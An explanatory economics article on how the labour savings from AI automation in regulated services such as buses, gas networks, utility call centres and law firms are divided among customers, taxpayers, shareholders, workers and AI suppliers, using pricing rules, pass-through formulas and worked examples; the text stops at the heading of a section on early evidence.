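# Who captures the cost savings when AI automates regulated service work

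## What a labour saving is and who can claim it

In a regulated service, a public body controls the price, limits who may enter the trade or chooses the operator. Examples include gas and electricity networks, many buses and railways, taxis, company auditing and much of medicine. Labour is a large part of the cost of many of these services, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of the work, from preparing quotations and scheduling repair crews to driving vehicles. A firm that needs fewer paid hours to provide the same service has lower costs. In a competitive trade, its rivals would eventually make the same cut and prices would fall. Where a public body sets the price or keeps rivals out, the saving can go to someone other than customers, and who receives it depends largely on the pricing rule.

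Stern (2017), in *Competition, Economic Regulation and Affordability in Infrastructure Industries*, traces this kind of public control back to Britain's canals, whose promoters held 21-year franchises that fixed tolls and capped dividends. Railways came next, then telephones and electricity. Economists usually justify the control on the grounds that building a second network beside the first would be wasteful. Stern gives more weight to the fact that households and businesses cannot do without these services, so they press governments to keep them affordable.

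### One hour of one bus

Running a bus in service for an hour in Great Britain outside London cost £60.45 in February 2026, according to *Bus Industry Costs in February 2026* (2026), a survey by the operators' trade body, the Confederation of Passenger Transport. The driver accounted for £27.35 of that, other staff for £7.53, and fuel, oil and tyres for £7.33. The companies that answered run about 85% of the distance buses cover outside London, so the average is representative, though the operators supplied the figures themselves.

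A bus driven by a computer is still mostly a thought experiment. *The useless bus* (Wolmar, 2026) reported that the trial buses in Cambridge still carry a person in the driving seat, ready for an emergency. Singapore's transport authority dropped a plan for six driverless buses on two routes in favour of smaller trials, according to AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026). Rail in the United States is only a little further along. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (Mcmurray, 2026) found that almost every mass transit system there still requires an operator on board, though Honolulu's automated line is an exception.

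The £27.35 is a gross figure. The net saving is the labour cost removed, minus the AI supplier's charges, supervision, transition costs and any loss of quality. The AI supplier is the company that sells the model, software or automated vehicle to the firm that provides the service. Wolmar doubts that a driverless bus would produce any net saving. He puts the cost of a driver for a bus that works twelve hours a day at not much above £75,000 a year, and thinks that sensors and a control-room team would cost more. His figure for the driver looks low, because twelve hours of service on 300 days a year would cost about £98,000 at the trade body's rate. But he gives no price for the sensors or the control room, and without those prices nobody can tell whether a driverless bus would produce a net saving.

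Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI supplier charges £10 per bus hour, remote supervision costs £4 and the transition costs £1.35. That would leave a net saving of £12 to divide.

Five groups can claim a part of the money:

- Customers gain if fares fall, or if fares rise more slowly than they would have. The second is more likely to be what passengers see. English bus fares rose 7% in the year to March 2025, against 3% for consumer prices generally, according to the Department for Transport's *Annual bus statistics* (2025). An operator or authority could also spend the saving on more frequent buses at the same fare.
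- Taxpayers gain if the public contribution shrinks. In the bus trade they are nearly as large a customer as the passengers: the National Audit Office's *Local Bus Services in England* (2025) put public funding at 50% of the sector's revenue in 2023-24. The trade magazine Passenger Transport published almost the same share for England outside London, 49.8%, up from 37.8% five years earlier.
- Shareholders gain whatever remains as profit after tax. Some bus companies belong to councils, and there the shareholder and the local taxpayer are the same party.
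- Remaining workers gain if the firm shares the saving in higher pay, shorter hours or safer jobs. On a driverless bus these would be engineers, controllers and remote supervisors.
- The AI supplier gains by the amount that its charge exceeds its own costs. It collects before the others do, because its £10 comes out of the gross saving and the other four divide only what is left.

A lower price can benefit taxpayers as well as customers, so the two categories in the list overlap. On 28% of bus journeys in England, the passenger travels on a concession for older, disabled or young people, and the local authority reimburses the operator. A lower fare on those journeys can reduce what the local authority pays without changing what the passenger pays.

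### Pass-through, incidence and rent

The pass-through rate is the change in price divided by the change in unit cost that caused it. If the bus operator's net saving is £12 an hour and it lowers its price by £6 an hour, the rate is 0.5, meaning half the saving reaches the buyer. The rate depends on competition and demand.

Incidence is how a gain or burden is finally divided among buyers, firms, workers and others, regardless of who receives or pays it first. The idea comes from the study of taxes, and the bus figures include an example. In April 2025 Britain raised employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax. Bus operators pay the tax to the government, and the cost category that includes it rose from 5.2% to 6.8% of their costs in the year to February 2026. Their accounts show that they paid the tax, but not who bore the increase. Passengers bear it if fares go up, councils if operators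 bid higher for contracts, and drivers if their next pay rise is smaller.

Pass-through measures only the effect on the price, and the buyer who pays that price may pass the benefit on. If the buyer is a transport authority, a pass-through rate of 0.5 means it pays £6 less for each bus hour. It may then cut fares, run more buses or fill a gap in another budget. An estimate that stops at the contract price therefore gives the pass-through rate but not the incidence.

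Economists use "rent" to mean income above what is needed to keep a worker or an investor in the business. If investors would supply capital to a gas network for a 5% return and they earn 7%, the extra two percentage points are rent. A driver also receives a rent if the job pays £4 an hour more than their best alternative, after allowing for other differences between the jobs. Price control and limits on entry often create rents, and automation can move them from one group to another without lowering prices for the public.

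### Two accounts

The displaced driver is deliberately left off the list of claimants. Any estimate needs one account of how the saving is divided and another of what displaced workers lose, and the two must stay separate until the end.

The driver's £27.35 wage was the price of a service, driving, that the operator has stopped buying. The money the operator no longer pays is the gross saving. The lost wage should therefore not be treated as a negative share or described as having "gone to" the shareholders. Dividing the saving among the claimants and then entering the wage as another share counts the same money twice.

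The worker's loss also differs from the operator's saving. Wages, excluding payroll tax and pensions, make up about £23.40 of the cost of a bus hour. A driver who moves at once to a job that pays £4 less for the same time loses £4. One who finds no job loses the full £23.40, less any benefits, until they find work, and one who was about to retire may lose very little. The operator's net saving is £12 in every case. The two amounts can change independently, so neither is a fixed fraction of the other.

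Redundancy pay belongs in both accounts because it is a transition cost that reduces the firm's net saving, and it offsets part of the worker's loss.

This bookkeeping makes automation look better than it is if the analyst publishes only the first account, which can show gains all round because the people who lost their jobs are counted in the second. Completing both accounts and publishing them side by side avoids this. A reader may then decide that a pound lost by a redundant driver matters more than a pound gained by a pension fund. That judgement requires honest figures for both, which mixing the accounts earlier would distort.

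### Five pricing rules

Public bodies use many formulas, but most regulated services come under one of five rules, or a mixture of them.

| Rule | How the price comes about | Who holds the saving on the first day | What can move it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-service regulation | A regulator adds up approved costs and an allowed return on capital | The firm | The next price review |
| Price cap | A regulator fixes prices or revenue for several years in advance | The firm, apart from any gain the regulator has already deducted | Sharing with customers; the next reset |
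| Franchise contract | An authority grants an exclusive right for a fixed term, often after bidding | The operator, unless the authority reimburses actual costs | Contract terms; the next competition |
| Fee schedule set by a payer | A government programme or insurer lists what it pays for each task | The practice or clinic that does the task | A revision of the schedule |
| Limited entry with free prices | Licensed firms set their own prices | The licensed firm | Competition among licence holders; bargaining by large customers |

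The firm appears in every row because it stops paying the wage before anyone else changes a price. The rules differ in how long they let the firm keep the saving.

Cost-of-service regulation is the traditional American method of setting electricity rates. As Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes it, a utility recovers its prudently incurred operating costs and earns a regulated return on its invested capital. Wages are an operating cost, so a smaller wage bill should lower rates once the regulator reviews the books. Until that review, a delay known as regulatory lag, the utility charges the old rates and keeps the difference. Because the utility earns a return on equipment it owns but not on wages, it may prefer to buy an expensive machine even where rented software would do the job for less.

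British gas networks work under a price cap that can give customers part of a saving before the company has made it. The *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), the energy regulator Ofgem's settlement for 2026 to 2031, assumes that even the best network company can become 1% more productive each year, and links this to the growing use of data, digitisation and AI. Ofgem reduces the company's modelled cost allowances to reflect this assumed gain, called ongoing efficiency, as the Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026) explains. The reduction applies whether or not the company achieves the gain, but customers may not keep all of it, because they and the company share any difference between the reduced allowance and actual spending. In gas transmission, the company keeps 39 pence of each £1 it underspends and bears 39 pence of each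 £1 it overspends, while customers receive or pay the other 61 pence.

Ofgem's 1% efficiency target has drawn objections from both sides. The gas distributor Cadent says that the available economic evidence does not support 1%. Citizens Advice, the statutory consumer body, argues in its *Application for Permission to Intervene in Energy Licence Modification Appeal 2026* (2026) that AI will save far more than 1% and that companies will keep part of the excess. It also points to a gap in the cap. Three gas distributors offer automatic quotation tools for disconnections and other services, but distributors typically still charge customers assessment and design fees. Citizens Advice says this makes customers pay twice if the efficiency target is too low. It does not say how much the fees bring in, so the example shows one way a firm can keep a saving but gives little indication of the amount.

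### The order of work

An estimate goes through six steps, and the order matters because each one uses the result of the one before.

1. Measure the net saving per unit of service: per bus hour, per gas connection, per audit. Include lost quality. Wolmar points out that passengers ask drivers about destinations and connections, and a bus that cannot answer is a slightly worse bus.
2. Find the pricing rule. One company can work under several. In England outside London in the year to March 2025, the Department for Transport counted 578 million commercial bus miles, 125 million that councils supported and 33 million under public control. The same automated bus could enrich its operator on one street and save a council money on the next.
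3. Choose a pass-through rate. AI has too short a record in these services to supply one, so the rate has to come from earlier changes in fuel prices, taxes or wages, with a plain statement of how close the analogy is.
4. Allow for delay. If a contract has five years to run at a fixed price, the operator may keep five years of savings even though the next contract passes on every penny.
5. Add the workers' account: how many people lose their jobs, for how long, and what they earn afterwards.
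6. Judge. Only here do the two accounts meet, and only here does it make sense to ask whether the result is fair or whether the public body should change the rule.

The most common mistake comes after the third step, when the analyst finds a pass-through rate of 0.5 and counts the other half of the saving as the firm's gain. In the bus example, the operator saves £12 and cuts its price by £6, which leaves £6. If its engineers and controllers, who are now harder to replace, win pay rises worth £2 per bus hour, £4 of extra profit remains, and corporation tax at 25% takes £1 of it. Shareholders get £3, which is a quarter of the net saving and half of what the analyst counted as the firm's gain.

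The AI supplier can reduce the operator's extra profit further. If it sees how well the operator is doing and raises its charge by £2 when the contract is renewed, while fares and wages stay the same, the extra profit falls to £2 before tax and £1.50 after tax.

Even the shareholders' part of the saving may go to former shareholders. An investor who expects a network to beat its allowances will pay more for it, so the seller receives the expected gain. Citizens Advice cites Engie's agreed purchase of UK Power Networks, an electricity distributor, at 1.5 times the value of its regulated assets, and says such premiums suggest excessive returns or expected outperformance. If some of that premium reflects expected savings from automation, the sellers receive the value of those savings in advance, and the new owner needs them just to earn an ordinary return.

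## Measuring the saving after the AI supplier is paid

Companies that install AI usually announce how much of the work it does. McKinsey's *How utilities can rewire customer operations with agentic AI* describes a utility that cut its incoming calls by about half after a programme that included an AI voice assistant. *Pacific Gas and Electric Company saves 35,000 labor hours with PolyAI*, a case study of the Californian utility's voice assistant, reports a "containment" rate of 67%, meaning that about two-thirds of calls ended without a human adviser. The 35,000 hours in its title are roughly what 20 people work in a year. Both accounts promote the kind of project they describe, and containment rates and hours saved don't measure savings in money.

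### From half the calls to a net saving

Suppose a utility call centre answers a million calls a year and costs £5 million to run. Calls to British utilities last eight to nine minutes, according to Odigo's *AI in UK Contact Centre Verticals*, which draws on research by the analysts ContactBabel. If an adviser costs £18 an hour to employ and spends three-quarters of paid time on calls, an hour of call handling costs £24, a call of 8.5 minutes costs £3.40, and the advisers' pay comes to £3.4 million a year. The pay figures, and any figures below without a source, are invented, so the result illustrates the method and is not an estimate for any real company.

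Now an AI system takes half the calls. Labour is 68% of the £5 million total, so halving it saves £1.7 million. The saving is less than half the total because the building, the managers and the existing software cost the same as before.

Automating half the calls also removes less than half the work, because the easy calls go first. The best official evidence comes from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which has been moving taxpayers to online services. The National Audit Office's *HMRC* (2024) found that the average call advisers answered grew 21% longer between 2019-20 and 2022-23, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds. Advisers' total hours on calls fell by only 6%. Together the two figures imply that they answered about 22% fewer calls. If the calls left to the utility's advisers lengthen by the same 21%, the workload falls by 1 − (0.5 × 1.21), or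 39.5%, which is worth £1,343,000. The true figure could be lower, because the utility is moving a larger share of its calls than HMRC did, so the remaining calls may lengthen by more.

Freed time saves money only when the company stops paying for it. Suppose the company stops paying for three-quarters of it, through redundancies or unfilled vacancies, and uses the rest for other work. Four costs reduce the saving. Advisers retake one AI-handled call in twenty because the answer was wrong or incomplete. Two people check transcripts and correct the system. Installation and redundancy pay cost £450,000, spread over three years. The AI supplier charges 60 pence a call.

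| Step | £ thousand a year |
|---|---|
| Half the call centre's cost | 2,500 |
| Half the advisers' pay | 1,700 |
| Adviser time actually freed | 1,343 |
| Pay that leaves the payroll | 1,007 |
| Repeat calls | −103 |
| Supervision | −90 |
| Transition costs | −150 |
| AI supplier's charge | −300 |
| **Net saving** | **364** |

The net saving is about a seventh of the £2.5 million, or 36 pence for each call the centre receives. It depends heavily on how much of the freed time the company stops paying for. If that is only half, the company saves only £29,000 a year.

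The AI bill matters nearly as much. The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer query it resolves, which is above the cost of many offshore human agents. Gartner expects data centres to become more expensive, suppliers to stop subsidising their prices, and harder queries to need more computing and expensive specialists. At $3 (about £2.25) per resolved query, the utility in the example would lose about £370,000 a year, even without the separate cost of supervision, which Gartner's figure may partly include. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its forecast may prove too high. But the supplier's fee is seldom the whole bill. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, lists the software that coordinates the model with a company's other systems, the controls on what it may do, and the tools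 that fetch company information for it.

### Signs of an overstated saving

The most common sign that a claimed saving has not cut spending is that staff move to other work while the wage bill stays the same. In May 2026 Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that as more people serve themselves online, HMRC's advisers can concentrate on those who need help by phone (Parallel Parliament, *Revenue and Customs*, 2026). Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) makes a similar case for an AI tool that finds information for the staff who plan customers' connections. It estimates a saving of up to $30 million over two years, and describes employees spending less time on research and more on customers. Customers may well get better service in both cases, but if PG&E's team stays the same size, there is no $30 million to share.

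Redeploying staff saves money when the company would otherwise have hired. A utility with a growing queue of connection requests may avoid recruiting 50 planners by making its existing ones faster. The analyst should therefore compare the company's staffing with what it would have needed without the AI, and ask for the recruitment plan it dropped.

A saving can also turn out to be a cost shifted to customers. HMRC's callers and their agents spent 7.0 million hours waiting for an adviser in 2022-23, up from 3.2 million three years earlier. Even at £10 an hour, the extra waiting was worth £38 million, which the department's accounts don't include. Some of the money saved also had to be put back. *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines* (Williams, 2024) reports that the Treasury announced the extra funding hours after the audit office concluded that HMRC had cut helpline staff too early. HMRC's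 programme was mostly ordinary digital services rather than AI, but the analogy is close because the planned saving rested on the same assumption that callers would stop needing people.

### How a supplier with market power sets its charge

The 60 pence in the example is a price that somebody chose. A profit-maximising supplier with some power over its price follows the Lerner rule:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

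P is the price of one unit, here one handled call. MC is the marginal cost, or what the supplier spends to handle one more call, mostly on computing. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The left side is the fraction of the price that exceeds marginal cost. If buyers can easily go elsewhere, ε is large and the price stays close to marginal cost. With a marginal cost of 20 pence and an elasticity of 1.5, the rule gives a price of 60 pence. The supplier then makes £200,000 a year above its marginal cost on the utility's half-million calls, while the utility saves £364,000. The supplier's share of the combined £564,000 is 35%.

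The rule assumes that buyers respond gradually to price, but a utility can keep its advisers instead, which limits what the supplier can charge. In the example the limit is £1.33 a call, at which the net saving is zero. This is far below the £3.40 that a human call costs, because much of that cost remains on the payroll and the utility must also pay for supervision, repeat calls and the transition. A supplier without rivals could charge almost £1.33 and take nearly the whole gain.

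After installation, the most the utility would pay rises to £1.63, because going back to advisers would not recover the £450,000 it has already spent. It would pay even more if going back meant recruiting and training new advisers. A low price in the first contract may therefore be a poor guide to the price in the second. A transport authority that depends on one supplier of automated vehicles can face the same problem.

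Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, build this ceiling into a model of an economy that imports its AI from a foreign supplier. In one sector, AI takes over all the unskilled work. The displaced workers crowd into a second sector, where their arrival lowers wages. The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm. Without an access fee, firms adopt the AI only if

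p ≤ u·w − e·s

Here p is the usage fee, u is the unskilled labour that the AI replaces per unit of output, w is the unskilled wage, e is any extra skilled labour that the AI needs, and s is the skilled wage. In a call centre, the fee cannot exceed the advisers' pay saved minus the supervisors' pay added. The formula uses wages after every firm has adopted the AI. Displacement has lowered wages by then, so the ceiling is lower than it looked before adoption. A monopoly supplier will typically use both kinds of fee to charge right up to the ceiling, and if a government caps one, the supplier raises the other.

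The paper's most striking result is a "double harm" to displaced workers. Their real wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and fall again when the supplier raises its price. Economists would usually expect the price rise to help them, because a dearer machine makes people more attractive to hire. It fails to help under these conditions:

- Adoption is all or nothing, and the fee is still below the ceiling, so a small increase brings back no jobs.
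- The automated sector takes a large enough part of household spending for its higher prices to hurt.
- The rest of the economy can absorb the displaced workers only at lower pay.
- The fees go abroad and do not return as domestic income.

The result is most certain where skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the second sector. If employers there need the two in nearly fixed proportions, unskilled workers may lose less or even gain. The analysis is theoretical, with no estimate of the size of the harm. One call centre is too small to affect wages, and an access fee can't deter new entrants to a monopoly network, because there are none. For a single regulated company, the useful parts of the analysis are the ceiling and the money that leaves the country.

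### Should a supplier charge less than it can?

Some AI companies say they serve humanity as well as their shareholders. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, ask what such a company should charge. They change the Lerner rule to (P − MC)/P = M/ε, where M reflects the company's motives. M is 1 for a company that wants only profit and 0 for one that sells at marginal cost. Concern for total welfare lowers M, while concern about disrupting labour markets raises it, sometimes above 1 in the early years.

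The paper applies the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming a monopolist whose AI does each job at half the human cost. A pure profit-maximiser initially charges a 32% markup over marginal cost, so the AI costs the buyer 66% of the old wage. The markup rises to 50% in the long run, as workers leave the occupation and stop competing with the AI. A company that also values total welfare charges a markup of about 15% at first and 20% later. If it also values redistribution and stable labour markets, its initial markup is 33% for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% for AI that replaces highly paid ones. Call-centre work is low-paid, so this company's initial price for AI there would be almost the same as the pure profit-maximiser's.

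Lehr and Restrepo conclude that AI companies with considerable market power should mostly refrain from using it. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses.) Two of their assumptions fit a regulated utility badly. They assume that buyers want much more of a service when it gets cheaper, which gives the monopolist a reason to keep its price down. But households don't call their gas company much more often because calls are cheaper to answer, so a monopolist selling to call centres would probably price nearer the ceiling. They also assume that the firms buying the AI compete with each other and pass on their savings. A utility with a fixed price can keep the savings from a cheap AI contract until the regulator resets the price, so the AI company's restraint would benefit the utility's shareholders in the meantime.

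### Rivals and open-weight models

All these models give the supplier considerable market power, but whether it will have that power is disputed. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a leading model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs little, and a popular product collects data that can make it better and still more popular.

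Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small relative to the revenue they make possible, and that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib also argue that progress now depends more on the practice environments that engineers build for models than on data from users' conversations. They cite OpenAI's prices as well, which fell from $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers bill for) for its o3 model in April 2025 to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August.

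Their argument is persuasive against the idea of a single permanent monopolist. It is a weaker guide to what a particular buyer will pay, because a few competing firms can still charge well above cost. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price of matching the best model of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet they accounted for less than 30% of the tokens, so many buyers were paying for something the tests don't measure, such as reliability or convenience. The average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, because customers kept moving to better models.

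Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity just above one, but this estimate should not be used in the Lerner rule, where a value of 1.1 would imply a price eleven times marginal cost. The estimate comes mostly from day-to-day price changes among companies that host the same model, and customers have far more chance to switch over a year. It may also still be biased.

A utility probably does not need the best model available to answer billing questions, so it ought to benefit from this competition. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that closed suppliers will cut prices most for middling users, who might otherwise switch to open models. But utilities often buy from a specialist that has connected a model to their billing and outage systems. If the specialist can easily replace the model but the utility cannot easily replace the specialist, the specialist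 can keep the benefit of cheaper models.

### What suppliers earn now

Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026, in Fortune) reports that the company had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, the operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts, which competition should produce, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

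*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion, or 58% of revenue. If all of that were the marginal cost of serving customers, 42% of the price would be above marginal cost. The gap is probably larger, since some of the computing is used to develop new models. An AI supplier can therefore charge well above marginal cost and still earn little or no profit overall. Much of what a utility pays its supplier goes on to chip makers and data-centre owners.

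These margins may not last. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) put the quarter's short-term computing contracts at $5 billion, and Anthropic expects to replace such contracts with cheaper long-term capacity. It could then lower its prices or make higher profits.

An estimate that covers several years should therefore use more than one AI charge. In the call-centre example, the company saves £564,000 a year if competition lowers the charge to the marginal cost of 20 pence, and nothing if the supplier can raise it to £1.33.

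## How far a firm free to set its price would cut it

After paying its AI supplier, a licensed firm that sets its own fees, such as an audit or law firm, decides how much of the remaining saving to pass on to customers through lower prices. That amount also matters where a public body controls the price, because customers would get that much of the saving without any control.

### From competition to monopoly

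The standard formulas come from Weyl and Fabinger's *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, a 2012 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013. They deal mainly with taxes, but a saving of £1 a unit affects a firm's decisions in the same way as removing a tax of £1 a unit.

In a perfectly competitive market, where no firm can influence the price, the pass-through rate ρ (rho) is

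ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

Here εD is the elasticity of demand, as in the Lerner rule, and εS is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when firms receive 1% more for it. When the cost of each unit falls by £1, the price falls by £ρ and firms keep the remaining £(1 − ρ). Purchases therefore grow in proportion to εD × ρ, and output in proportion to εS × (1 − ρ). The two must match, and solving for ρ gives the formula.

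If firms can easily expand at the same unit cost, εS is very large and ρ is close to 1. If they can't expand at all, εS and ρ are both zero. For example, if a city issues 1,000 taxi licences and every taxi is already busy, lower driving costs don't put more taxis on the street. The fare that balances supply and demand therefore stays the same, and the licence holders keep the saving.

A monopolist chooses its price. Take a firm facing the demand line P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in pounds and Q the number of units sold. If each unit costs c, profit is (P − c) × (100 − P), which is highest when

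P = (100 + c) / 2

Every £1 cut in unit cost lowers the price by 50 pence, so ρ = 1/2. When the unit cost falls from £40 to £30, the price falls from £70 to £65. The same rate applies to any straight demand line, however steep, as long as each extra unit costs the same to supply.

It doesn't apply to curved demand. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the Lerner rule makes the price a fixed multiple of cost, P = c × ε/(ε − 1), and the pass-through rate is

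ρ = ε / (ε − 1)

This is always above 1. A monopolist never chooses a price where ε is below 1, because it could charge more, sell less and still take in more money.

Pass-through depends heavily on the shape of the demand curve. At £70 the straight line has an elasticity of 70/30, or 2.33. A curve through the same point with a constant elasticity of 2.33 gives a pass-through rate of 1.75, so the £10 saving would cut the price by £17.50 instead of £5. Two analysts could agree on the firm's costs, price, sales and customers' response to a small price change, and still produce pass-through estimates that differ more than threefold.

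When the demand curve is a straight line, customers respond less and less, in percentage terms, as the price falls, so the firm soon has little to gain from cutting further. On the other curve, they respond as strongly as before. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the Office of Fair Trading, then a British competition authority, describes the curvature of demand as critical to pass-through and extremely difficult to measure. An analyst who assumes that a monopolist passes on half of a cost saving is therefore making an assumption about the shape of the demand curve, and should test other shapes.

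### Dividing the gain

Most markets lie between the two extremes. Weyl and Fabinger describe them with a number θ (theta), which is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. The Lerner rule then becomes (P − MC)/P = θ/ε. In the Cournot model, where n identical firms sell the same product and each decides how much to supply, θ is 1/n. For a small saving, the ratio of the customers' gain to the firms' gain is

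ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ)

The top line shows how much customers gain on each unit per £1 saved, and the bottom line shows how much firms gain. Under perfect competition the bottom line is 1 − ρ, because firms keep whatever they don't pass on. Under monopoly it is 1, so the firm gains the full £1 however much it passes on. The example shows how this is possible.

| | Unit cost £40 | Unit cost £30 | Change |
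|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £70 | £65 | −£5 |
| Units sold | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Profit | £900 | £1,225 | +£325 |
| Consumer surplus | £450 | £612.50 | +£162.50 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The monopolist passes on half the cost cut to its customers, yet its profit rises by twice as much as consumer surplus.

If the firm had left the price at £70, it would have saved £10 on each of 30 units, or £300. Lowering the price to £65 costs it £5 on each of those units, or £150, but it also sells five more units at a margin of £35 each, which adds £175. The firm therefore earns £25 more than it would have at £70. Customers gain the £150, plus £12.50 of surplus on the extra units.

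If the saving is very small, even the £25 disappears. The monopolist had already set its price where a small change makes no difference to profit, so it gains only the saving on its existing sales. The customers' gain is additional and comes from sales that the high price had been preventing.

The bus operator in the first section saved £12 an hour, cut its price by £6 and kept the other £6. It would have kept more if the lower price had brought in extra work at a profit, but it sold the same number of hours as before.

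With straight-line demand and a constant unit cost, the Cournot model gives these results:

| Number of firms | θ | Price cut per £1 saved by every firm | Customers' gain per £1 gained by firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | £0.67 | £1.00 |
| 4 | 1/4 | £0.80 | £2.00 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | Close to £1.00 | Firms gain almost nothing |

Going from one firm to four raises the pass-through rate from 0.5 to 0.8 and the customers' gain from half the firms' gain to twice it.

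None of this applies where a public body holds the price below the one the firm would choose. If the monopolist in the example faces a ceiling of £60, it charges £60 both before and after the saving, because it would otherwise charge £70 and then £65. The pass-through rate is therefore zero. The firm's profit on 40 units rises from £800 to £1,200, and customers gain nothing from the saving until the public body lowers the ceiling. They still pay £5 less than if the firm set its own price, so low pass-through doesn't prove that price control has failed them, but it does make the date of the next reset important.

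### Marginal and fixed labour

So far the saving has reduced marginal cost. Now suppose that AI replaces part of the monopolist's finance team and saves £300 a year however much the firm sells. The most profitable price is still £70, because the saving is the same at any price, so the firm keeps the whole £300. The earlier saving of £10 a unit was also worth £300 at the old level of sales, but it gave customers £162.50.

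Whether a worker's wage is a marginal cost depends on what the firm is selling. A driver's wage is a marginal cost of running a bus for another hour, so it should affect the price an operator bids for a contract. But it isn't part of the cost of carrying another passenger on a bus that is already running. Driverless buses could therefore make contracts cheaper without changing fares on a commercial route, unless the operator also runs more buses and needs to fill them.

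In practice, many firms seem to take fixed costs into account when setting prices. RBB Economics cite a 1995 survey in which about 70% of 600 American manufacturers said they based prices on full costs. A later statistical study was inconclusive on whether full-cost pricing best describes what firms do. Over a longer period, more costs become variable anyway, since a company can shrink its head office or decline to replace it. Lower fixed costs can also attract new rivals, who then bring prices down, but a limit on licences prevents this.

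How the AI supplier charges matters for the same reason, apart from the supplier's markup. Suppose the software saves the monopolist £10 of labour a unit and the supplier charges £5 a unit. Marginal cost falls by only £5 and the price by £2.50. The supplier collects £162.50, the firm gains £156.25 and customers together gain about £78. If the supplier instead collects the same £162.50 as a yearly licence fee, marginal cost falls by the full £10 and the price falls by £5, to £65. The firm gains £162.50, and so do its customers together. A transport authority or a large client that can influence how its contractor buys AI would do better with the licence, provided the supplier doesn't set the fee much higher.

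### One firm or the whole industry

A firm has less reason to cut its price when only its own costs fall than when its rivals' costs fall too. RBB Economics explains that, in the Cournot model, the pass-through rate for one firm's saving is the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms.

With the same demand line but four firms whose unit cost is £40, the price is £52 and each firm earns £144. If one firm adopts AI and its cost falls to £30, the price falls by only £2. The adopter's profit rises to £400, while each of the others loses £44. Once all four have adopted, the price is £44 and each earns £196. The first adopter's total gain since the start has then shrunk from £256 to £52, while the customers' has grown from £98 to £416.

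When firms sell differentiated services and compete on price, one that adopts AI usually cuts its price, and its rivals respond with smaller cuts. RBB Economics found some empirical support for the view that customers receive a larger share of industry-wide savings than of savings made by one firm, but no clear evidence on the size of the difference. This distinction doesn't apply to a gas network with no rival in its area.

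A low pass-through rate in the first years of AI could mean only that few firms have adopted it. Before projecting that rate forward, an analyst would need to know how many competitors have the same software.

Rivals' savings can also push a firm's price up. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) model an expensive law firm that competes with a cheaper one. Clients allow AI on some matters and forbid it on others, and the researchers assume that clients are more sensitive to price where they allow it. When AI improves the cheaper firm's service, that firm wins some of the price-sensitive work. If the expensive firm does not adopt AI itself, its markup over marginal cost is 1 divided by the average price sensitivity of the work it keeps, so the markup rises as it loses the more price-sensitive work.

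Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm loses 1% of its price-sensitive work and 0.2% of the rest when it raises its hourly rate by $1. If it has equal amounts of each, it loses 0.6% of its work overall, and its most profitable markup is $167 an hour. If the price-sensitive work shrinks to a quarter of the total, the overall loss falls to 0.4% and the most profitable markup rises to $250 an hour.

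The largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours barely grew, and demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. This fits the model, but much of the shift in work between firms began before generative AI. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, also found no systematic sign that demand fell faster in the specialties where AI performs best. The rise in fees may therefore have had little to do with AI.

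### First evidence on AI and prices

Two American studies have looked for an effect of AI on prices across whole industries, and they reached opposite results.

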